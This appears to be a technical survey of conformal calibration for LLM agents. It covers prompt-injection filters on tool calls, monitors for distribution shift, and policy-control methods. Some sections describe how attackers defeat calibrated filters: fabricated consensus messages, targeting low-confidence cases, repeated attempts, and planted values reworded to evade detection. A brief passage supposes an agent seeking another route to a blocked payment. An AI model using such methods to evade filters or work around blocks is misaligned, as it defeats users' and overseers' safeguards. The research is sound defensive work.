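The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel and banking tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions. Yu and colleagues replayed 984 runs from each of two 14-billion-parameter models. When they calibrated the filter on harmful actions as a share of executed actions, that share stayed within its limit. But in three of the four cases they report, the same percentage of runs contained a harmful event with the filter as without it (13.3% in two cases and 22.5% in the third).

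Calibrating on whole runs kept the average share of harmful runs within the limit at every reported setting, but at strict limits the filter stopped almost every run. The harm counts come from automatic rules that Yu and colleagues wrote and have not independently checked for errors.

### Separate limits for accounts and credentials

An average can also hide harm inside a single tool call, as the earlier payee example showed. Rahman and colleagues (July 2026) group a call's fields by role, including targets (recipients and payment accounts), credentials, commands and ordinary content. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's intent and the filter lets the new value through.

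About 12% of the fields in the data were targets, so a 1% limit over all fields permits violations in about 8% of targets. A company could limit violations to about 1% of targets by lowering the overall limit to 0.12%. But a filter that cannot tell targets from other fields would then be just as strict with harmless content, so the agent would complete fewer tasks.

Rahman and colleagues give each role its own threshold and limit. Their filter compares a field's value with the untrusted text and the user's request, and gives a high score to a value that resembles only the untrusted text. If the score exceeds the role's threshold, the filter restores a trusted value when one is available. Otherwise, it withholds the field or refers it to a person.

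The researchers replayed AgentDojo runs from six language models. With a 10% limit across all fields, the violation rate for GPT-4o's target fields was 10.5% in one test split, although the average over 20 splits was 5.0%. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the overall violation rate was only 2.9%, but the filter let through every attacked target field. Separate limits reduced target violations to zero in both tests.

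With a 1% limit for targets, the average violation rate was between 0.0% and 0.3%, depending on the model, but the agents completed only 9.4% to 14.9% of tasks when the filter rejected every flagged call. These results came from a score computed using the attacker's text, which a real filter would not have. With a score that a company could use and a 2% limit, violations were still at most 0.2%. The limit still holds with a poor score, but the filter blocks more harmless fields.

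Credentials were too rare to have their own 1% limit, which requires at least 99 calibration fields. Each split had 0 to 22. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. They found no credential violations, but the guarantee covers only the pool's average. For GPT-4o, credentials made up roughly 3% of the pool, so a 1% limit on the pool would allow violations in about a third of the credential fields. A 1% limit for credentials alone, with 95% confidence, would require about 300 credential fields, and all six models together supplied about 91.

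### A classifier on another network's traffic

Calibrated systems can also fail when the data change without an attack. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (August 2026) tested this on its two-stage intrusion-detection pipeline. On familiar traffic, joint coverage averaged 92.7% against a 90% target, and the lowest coverage among the 12 combinations of model and dataset was 89.4%.

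The first-stage classifiers then received traffic from the other dataset, with the same weights and thresholds as before. Six models, each tested in both directions, gave 12 combinations with 2,000 traffic records apiece. In all 12, the prediction sets missed the right label for every record. (The second stage could not take part, because the two datasets have different attack variants.)

The classifiers' most probable label was still right for up to 78% of records, but for only 0.6% in the worst case. High accuracy and zero coverage can occur together because the threshold depends on confidence. On familiar traffic, the classifiers were almost certain of the right label, so calibration set a very high threshold. Qwen-3 32B, for example, included a label only if it gave that label a probability of at least 98.8%. On the new traffic, it never gave the right label more than 86.6%.

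Usually no other label passed the threshold either, so between 96% and 100% of the prediction sets were empty. An empty set always misses the right label, so with a 5% failure rate for the stage, at most 5% of sets are expected to be empty if the data are exchangeable. An operator who saw that share rise above 95% would know that something had changed, without labelling any records.

This warning appears only if the model becomes less confident on unfamiliar data. If the model is confidently wrong, each set contains one wrong answer and looks normal. The warning also has no effect unless the software treats an empty set as a reason to stop, rather than falling back on the most probable label or interpreting the empty set as no attack.

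### When an attacker chooses the cases

An attacker can produce this kind of confident mistake. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated language models on multiple-choice questions that the models answered alone. They then gave the models fabricated messages in which other models all chose the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%, though the questions had not changed.

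Coverage fell much more, from 87% to 47%, on questions where the models were unsure but the prediction sets had still contained the right answer. An attacker can find such questions without knowing the right answers. When Hu and Su attacked the 10% of questions with the lowest reported confidence, coverage on those fell from 92.2% to 51.9%. Overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%, so an operator who monitored the average could easily overlook the attack.

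They also attacked the rule that Wang, Xie and colleagues had proposed, under which the system acts alone only if the prediction set contains a single answer. When the false messages changed the models' pooled answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer 12.1% of the time. The figure was 71.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on its own, which was the largest model tested and had been the most confident before the attack.

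Reweighting the calibration data doesn't fix this. The weights correct for changes in how often each question occurs, but here those frequencies haven't changed, so all the weights equal 1. A company could treat the other models' messages as part of the input, but the attacker can change those messages after the company has estimated the weights.

An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each fraudulent invoice independently has a 1% chance of passing a filter, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the filter always gives the same text the same score, the attacker can then reuse the invoice that passed. The 1% rate applies only to invoices drawn from the calibration population, which no longer matches what the agent receives.

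Some conformal methods keep a guarantee by assuming a limit on what the attacker can do. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) enlarges the prediction sets to preserve coverage when an attacker changes the input by no more than a fixed distance. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) leaves the sets as they are and bounds how much coverage such changes can remove. Both approaches suit small changes to numerical inputs, such as the pixels of an image. They are harder to apply to an agent that reads email, because the attacker can write an entirely new message.

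### Recalibration and fixed rules

The usual response to these failures is to recalibrate on attacked data. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that calibrating on attacks of a suitable strength keeps coverage close to the target over a range of test attacks. Recalibration also returned coverage to 90% for Hu and Su, but mainly because the system asked a person for help on almost every question. It acted without help on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when there was no attack, and the prediction sets grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four possible answers.

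Rahman and colleagues found the same trade-off with tool calls. They tested attacks in which the planted value no longer appeared word for word in the text the filter reads. One version of their score then did worse than guessing at spotting violations. With a single fixed threshold and a 2% limit, violations occurred in 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating the limits for each role brought the average down to 0.04%, but the filter then blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields. Recalibration also requires labelled examples of the new attack, so it can't protect the company until someone has noticed the attack and collected those examples.

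Fixed thresholds did better against another kind of adaptive attacker, who picked the least detectable of several successful attacks. The target violation rate rose to between 3.6% and 6.5% with a single threshold for all fields, but stayed at zero with separate thresholds for each role. The separation by role probably explains most of this benefit. In eight other tests with new models or attacks, fixed thresholds for each role met the limit every time, even without the conformal correction. The correction helped when the researchers recalibrated on the new data, raising the share of tests within the limit from 89.4% to 97.5%. None of these attackers could use a model's gradients to optimise the attack text.

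A company can also use fixed allow-or-deny rules, which do not depend on a failure rate. For example, it might let the agent pay only accounts already on file, whatever an email says. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tested such rules against an attacker who knew about the defence and refined each attempt after seeing how the agent behaved. With ideal rules for each task, no attack succeeded in any of four groups of tasks, although the same attacker succeeded against unprotected agents. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested a system with two kinds of defence. Its fixed rule on who may authorise an action stopped every adaptive attack tested, while its defence inside the text-generation process could reduce attacks but not rule them out.

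Fixed rules can fail in other ways. A rule that allows payments only to known accounts blocks every genuine new supplier and does not stop a payment to the wrong known account. Rahman and colleagues compared their method with simplified versions of three rule-based systems. All used the same imperfect detector, so the results do not show how well the original systems work. The table gives averages over six models.

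| Defence | Attacks that change a high-risk field | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Tasks completed if trusted values are restored | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0.0% |
| Block the whole call | 1.0% | 22.0% | 27.2% | 44.8% |
| Trust labels on values | 2.1% | 22.2% | 27.5% | 30.4% |
| Fixed threshold for each field | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
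| Conformal limit over all fields | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Conformal limit for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The conformal limit for each role let no attacks through, but agents completed the fewest tasks under it. The fixed threshold let through about one attack in fifty and blocked or changed far fewer harmless fields. The better choice depends on how damaging a successful attack would be. A company could use both, with a strict rule for payment accounts and a calibrated limit for less dangerous fields.

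*ConfGuard* (2026) combines the approaches differently, in a monitor for agents that schedule industrial maintenance. The monitor uses a conformal interval for a machine's remaining life as a reference when checking the agent's decisions. But its safety test does not rely on the interval's coverage guarantee, because an attack would break exchangeability.

None of these studies reports deploying its method in a working product. CORA's tasks ran in a sandbox, while Rahman and colleagues and Yu and colleagues replayed recorded runs. In a replay, the agent cannot react when the filter blocks it. A live agent might look for another way to make a blocked payment, and the recorded runs used for calibration contain no such attempts.

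## Methods that combine constrained policies with conformal calibration

Two methods apply calibration to an agent's policy itself, whereas the filters that researchers tested in 2026 calibrate a separate threshold and leave the policy unchanged. Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization (CCPO) trains a policy with CPO's update and turns the policy's action probabilities into prediction sets. Conformal Policy Control accepts a policy from any training method and calibrates how far it may depart from an older, safe policy.

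### A cheap model and an expensive one

CCPO comes from Si, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*. Their system answers questions with two language models. The base model is cheap but often wrong, and the guide model is better but more expensive. In the main test these were LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each round has three steps:

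1. The base model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. The guide model reads both and either agrees or gives a corrected answer, without writing any reasoning of its own. This is fairly cheap, because providers charge less for text that a model reads than for text that it writes.
3. A small neural network, the policy, chooses one of three actions: return the base model's answer, return the guide's answer, or start another round.

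There are at most four rounds. In each new round, the base model also receives the earlier answers and the guide's replies. The policy's inputs include the guide's verdict, its uncertainty and the number of guide tokens used so far.

An ordinary policy takes one action at a time. CCPO takes every action whose probability is at least a threshold κ:

C(o) = { a : π(a | o) ≥ κ },

where o is what the policy observes. Suppose the policy gives the guide's answer a probability of 0.5, another round 0.3 and the base model's answer 0.2. With κ = 0.25, the program puts the guide's answer in the final set and also starts another round. With κ = 0.1, it adds the base model's answer too. Only "another round" leads to further choices, so four rounds produce at most eight answers.

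Training minimises the money spent, and reliability is the constraint:

minimise E[ money spent + λ · number of answers in the set ]

subject to P(the set contains the right answer, or no route produces it) ≥ 1 − α.

The weight λ on set size can be zero. As with MiCP, a question counts as covered if none of the possible answers is right. If 20% of questions are like that and the target is 90%, the sets need to contain the right answer for only 70% of all questions. A worse pair of models can therefore have higher coverage.

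### Training on an upper bound

An action is either in the set or not, so CPO has no usable gradient. Si and colleagues therefore train a policy that picks uniformly at random from the actions in the set, and they smooth the cut-off at κ. They then apply CPO's update with the KL divergence limited to 0.01.

The constraint applies to the whole set, but each training run follows only one route. If the program keeps two actions in the first round and three in the second, the random policy takes any particular two-round route with probability 1/6, so training counts each successful run of that kind six times to compensate. The weighted average then estimates the expected number of routes in the set that end in the right answer. This number is at least 1 whenever the set contains the right answer, so its average is an upper bound on how often the set contains it. Training requires this upper bound,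 plus the share of questions that no route can answer, to be at least 1 − α.

This requirement does not ensure that coverage itself reaches the target. Suppose that for 10% of questions, no route can give a right answer. For another 40%, the set contains right answers from both models, and for the remaining 50% it contains none. The expected number of right routes is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the training constraint evaluates to 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, or 90%, and is satisfied. Actual coverage is 40% + 10% = 50%.

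A lower bound would make the constraint sound. The chance that a single random route is right is one such bound, but using it would require single answers to reach the target, which the sets were meant to avoid. The printed formula also caps the factors that correct for the difference between the two policies, which can lower the estimate by an unknown amount.

### The sign of the threshold update

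After each training question, the program adjusts κ with the decaying-step method of Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates. The printed update is

κ ← κ + η(err − α),

where err is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss raises κ by 0.045. But κ is the lowest probability at which the program keeps an action, so raising it removes actions and shrinks the next set. A miss should enlarge the set. The original method adjusts a ceiling on nonconformity scores, for which the plus sign is correct. For κ it should be a minus.

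With the printed sign, misses would lead to more misses until every set was empty. The program probably uses the correct sign, because a baseline that applied the online update to an ordinary CPO policy had between 87.5% and 90.1% coverage in the four tests with a 90% target. Coverage that close to the target would be unlikely with the printed sign.

Even with the correct sign, the online method's guarantee that coverage approaches the target holds only if the policy converges. Its other guarantee is about average coverage over the training questions, while the policy is still changing, but a company needs to know the coverage of the finished policy.

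### Why the final calibration carries the guarantee

Si and colleagues solve this by freezing the trained policy and choosing κ again on 200 held-out questions. For each question, r is the highest κ at which the set still contains a right answer. A route is kept only if all its actions have a probability of at least κ. For example, if the right answer requires another round (probability 0.3) and then the guide's answer (probability 0.6), that route is kept up to κ = 0.3. When several routes are right, r comes from the one that is kept at the highest κ. If no route is right, the question counts as covered at any threshold, so r is 1.

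A new question is covered exactly when κ is at or below its r, so the problem becomes ordinary split conformal prediction, much as it did for Ren and colleagues' robot when they used the lowest confidence in a run. With 200 calibration questions and a 90% target, κ must be at or below r for 181 of them. By the ranking argument, coverage is then guaranteed to be at least 181/201, or about 90.05%.

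This argument does not depend on how the policy was trained, so the flawed constraint and the wrong sign do not invalidate it. An untrained network would have the same guarantee. Poor training leads to higher spending or larger sets. The guarantee still requires that the held-out questions be exchangeable with new ones and not be used to train or choose the policy.

### What CCPO saved

The table shows results on HotpotQA, whose questions require several linked facts, with LLaMA-2-7B as the base model and a 90% target. Si and colleagues used 200 test questions, and the costs are totals for all 200.

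| System | Cost (cents) | Coverage | Average rounds | Answers in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone, deciding when to stop | 827.0 | 90.8% | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| Both models, fixed uncertainty thresholds | 9.15 | 92.3% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| CPO, one answer | 4.70 | 83.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO, calibrated afterwards | 7.84 | 90.5% | 1.70 | 2.19 |
| CCPO | 6.55 | 90.2% | 1.34 | 2.35 |
| CCPO, with a penalty on set size | 7.03 | 90.3% | 1.48 | 2.22 |

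CCPO cost 16% less than CPO with calibration afterwards. Both had a final calibration, so the saving comes from accounting for prediction sets while training the policy. The small differences in coverage mean little, because the coverage of a threshold based on 200 questions varies by about 2 percentage points between calibration sets. Most of the saving compared with GPT-4o alone comes from using two models, since the cost was only 9.15 cents even with fixed thresholds.

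With no penalty on set size, the CCPO policy apparently returned nearly every answer it generated and mainly learned when another round was worthwhile. Each round produces two answers, so an average of 1.34 rounds can produce at most 2.68, and CCPO kept 2.35 of them. With a different base model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, it averaged 1.59 rounds and kept 3.18 answers, the maximum. The user still has to pick the right answer from the set. The results tables also don't give the share of questions that no route could answer, so the share of sets that contained a right answer is unknown.

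CCPO's cost advantage varied with the task. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, CCPO cost 7.95 cents with LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 22.25 cents for CPO with calibration afterwards. On HotpotQA with LLaMA-3.2-3B, CCPO cost 12% less than CPO with calibration afterwards, but some of that saving may be explained by its lower coverage (90.1%, compared with 93.2%).

With an 80% coverage target on MMLU, plain CPO did better than CCPO. It returned one answer to every question and had 86.0% coverage for 7.52 cents. CCPO had 80.1% coverage for 7.61 cents, and its sets contained 0.90 answers on average, so at least one in ten was empty. Sets are useful when single answers cannot reach the target, but single answers were enough to reach it here.

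### Losses that can rise and fall

Lowering the threshold κ can only add answers to the set, so it never turns a covered question into a miss. Calibration is harder when a company adjusts an agent's action probabilities, because a more cautious setting may then cause more harm in some cases. Conformal risk control assumes that more caution never increases harm, and Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that its guarantee can fail badly when this assumption is false.

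The failure occurs because testing more unsafe settings makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse an example in which every setting but the last is unsafe and losses are independent across settings. Suppose the limit is 10%, each unsafe setting causes harm in 20% of cases, and the last causes none. Calibration tries the settings in order and stops at the first that passes.

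With 99 calibration cases, an unsafe setting passes if it causes harm in at most 9 of them. The probability of this is about 0.27%. If there are 100 unsafe settings, at least one passes in 23% of calibrations, and the expected harm is 4.7%. If there are 1,000, these figures rise to 93% and 18.6%. With 999 calibration cases, an unsafe setting would almost never pass.

For m settings, n independent cases and losses between 0 and 1, Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the expected loss exceeds the limit by at most

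√(ln(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n · ln(2m))).

The proof assumes that the most cautious setting has an expected loss within the limit. With 100 settings, the excess is at most 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 1.8 points for 10,000. A company can subtract this amount from its limit before calibrating, provided the most cautious setting also meets the stricter limit. The paper also proves that the worst-case excess cannot shrink at a faster rate for this way of choosing a setting.

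A limit on harm per executed action leads to the same difficulty. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* rewrites that limit as

P(acts and is wrong) − α · P(acts) ≤ 0.

Each correct action lowers the left side, so a stricter threshold that blocks correct actions can raise it. The paper bounds the excess by how many ranks the threshold moves when one calibration case is removed. With α = 5%, 999 cases and an average largest move of 3 ranks, the left side is at most 0.0057. Dividing this by the share of cases in which the agent acts, then adding α, gives the limit on harm per executed action, but the printed result omits the division. If the agent acts in a tenth of cases, the limit is 10.7%, whereas the printed formula gives 5.6%.

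Prinster and colleagues search from the most cautious setting towards more permissive ones and choose the last setting before the first failure, so an isolated lucky pass further along no longer counts. With arbitrary losses, the expected loss can still exceed the limit, and they construct an example where it is 1.5 times the limit. If losses change smoothly with the setting, the expected loss exceeds the limit by at most the losses' steepest slope multiplied by the average shift in the chosen setting when one calibration case is replaced.

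They tested this rule on answers to medical questions, removing doubtful claims to limit the share of remaining claims that were false. Over 25 random splits, the average share stayed within each limit tested, from 0.5% to 10%. The rule kept at least as many true claims as the older method for such losses, which is stricter because it takes each case's highest loss over the more cautious settings before averaging.

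### Capping the change in a policy

*Conformal Policy Control* (March 2026) applies the same search to an agent's policy. The method starts with a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is within the limit, and a new policy π that developers have trained for higher reward. A cap β produces a policy between the two:

π_β(a | x) ∝ min( π(a | x), β · π₀(a | x) ).

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to sum to 1, and x is the situation in which the agent acts. A low cap gives the safe policy, and a high cap gives the new policy.

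Suppose the invoice agent can pay an invoice immediately or refer it to a clerk. The safe policy pays immediately in 10% of cases and the new policy in 80%. One in five immediate payments is wrong, referrals cause no harm, and the company accepts at most a 5% chance of a wrong payment per invoice.

| Cap β | Pay, before rescaling | Refer, before rescaling | Pays at once | Wrong payments per invoice |
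|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.022 | 0.2 | 10% | 2% |
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.2 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.67 | 0.067 | 0.2 | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.2 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.2 | 50% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.2 | 80% | 16% |

The highest acceptable cap is 0.67, at which the agent pays immediately 2.5 times as often as under the safe policy. Because of the rescaling, β is not the largest possible change in an action's probability.

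The company does not know that one payment in five is wrong, so it must choose the cap from the safe policy's records. Suppose these contain 1,000 invoices, with 900 referrals and 100 immediate payments, of which 20 were wrong. To estimate the harm at a cap of 0.67, calibration gives each payment a weight of 0.25/0.10 = 2.5 and each referral a weight of 0.75/0.90 = 0.83. The weights add up to 1,000 and the wrong payments contribute 20 × 2.5 = 50, so the estimated harm is 5%.

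As in conformal risk control, the calculation also assumes that the next case has the maximum loss, and here it gives that case the largest possible weight. This raises the estimate to 52.5/1,002.5 = 5.24%, so the cap has to fall to about 0.63, and the agent then pays at once in 23.9% of cases. With only 100 records in the same proportions, the cap would be 0.41 and the agent would pay at once in 16.9% of cases.

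The agent can choose an action by rejection sampling. It draws a proposal from the new policy, accepts it with probability min(1, β · π₀/π), and draws again after each rejection. At a cap of 0.63, it accepts every referral but only 7.8% of immediate payments, and needs about four draws per action on average. Rejection sampling does not require the rescaling factor, so it works even when there are too many possible actions to list, such as all sequences of text.

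### The guarantee and its stability term

For losses between 0 and B, Prinster and colleagues prove that

E[loss] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε is the expected relative change in the calibrated cap when one case is replaced. With α = 5% and B = 1, an ε of 1% gives a bound of 5.95%, and an ε of 10% gives 14.5%.

In the example with 1,000 records, replacing a correct payment with a wrong one lowers the cap from 0.63 to 0.59, a change of about 6%. Most replacements have much less effect, so ε is small. With 100 records, the same replacement lowers the cap from 0.41 to 0.29, a relative change of 41% on the theorem's scale. The theorem does not give a value for ε, so a company that reports only α leaves out part of the bound.

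The term is needed because the chosen cap affects which action comes next. As in the proof for conformal risk control, assuming the worst about the new case makes the calibration at least as cautious as if its outcome were known. But the cap depends on which case is the new one, and ε measures how much this matters. A 1% change in β changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%, so similar caps produce similar policies. This smoothness follows from the formula for π_β and requires no assumption about the environment.

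The theorem has several other conditions:

- The safe policy's true expected loss must be at most α.
- All the policies must be able to take the same actions, even if some have very low probabilities.
- The mix of situations, and the way the world responds to actions, must stay the same.
- The lowest cap must pass calibration on the available data, which the company can check.
- The weights must be exact.

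The last condition is a problem after the first round. If developers improve the policy repeatedly, the records come from several policies, each influenced by earlier data. Exact weights then require a sum over every possible order of the records. Prinster and colleagues instead treat the records as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies. They also estimate the new case's largest possible weight from a sample of proposals. The theorem covers neither approximation, so only experiments support the practical method.

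### Experiments with records and sequences

In the first experiment on policy control, a model chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wing sections and medical spending. It started with 48 records and selected ten more, one at a time, favouring those it was most uncertain about. The researchers labelled some records infeasible and were more likely to give unusual records this label, so the model's preference for uncertain records tended to lead it to infeasible ones. With a 20% limit, the calibrated cap kept the rate of infeasible choices under control while the model's test error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the cap.

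The second experiment used artificial problems that resemble protein design. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, many of which were infeasible, meaning they broke the rules for a valid sequence. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the results. Without control, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The cap kept the infeasible share near the chosen limit while the quality of the sequences still improved.

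The controlled policies slightly outperformed the uncontrolled one when the limit was above 60%, probably because they wasted fewer evaluations. A limit that high is reasonable if an infeasible proposal only wastes a little computing time, but useless for payments.

Prinster and colleagues also added the cap to an existing method for optimisation under unknown constraints. With the limit set at 40%, the violation rate stayed below it at all three sampling temperatures tested (the temperature controls how random the method's choices are). Without the cap, the violation rate was much higher, and changing the temperature barely lowered it. Rewards were similar or slightly better with the cap. None of these experiments involved an agent that uses tools over many steps.

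### What each method trains, calibrates and certifies

| | CCPO | Conformal Policy Control |
|---|---|---|
| Training | CPO's update, adapted to sets of actions | Any method |
| Calibrated quantity | κ, the lowest probability at which an action is kept | β, the cap on the new policy relative to the safe one |
| Calibration data | Questions with known answers, kept out of training | Losses recorded under the safe policy and later ones |
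| Certified result | The set contains a right answer, or no route produces one, for at least 1 − α of questions | Expected loss per action is at most α plus the stability term |
| Left uncertified | Money spent, and which answer the user picks | Reward, and the size of the stability term |

Conformal Policy Control comes closer than CCPO to enforcing a cost limit, because its guarantee is about losses from the policy's own actions. CCPO takes its constraint from a CMDP, but its final guarantee is about coverage. A company could also train a policy with CPO and then use conformal calibration to cap how far it departs from a safe policy.

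Extending the cap from single actions to whole runs is harder. The ratio between the two policies' probabilities becomes a product over all the steps, which quickly becomes extreme in long runs. Rejection sampling would also require the agent to complete a run before deciding whether to reject it. That is possible in a simulator, but a real agent might by then have taken an action that can't be undone, such as sending money.
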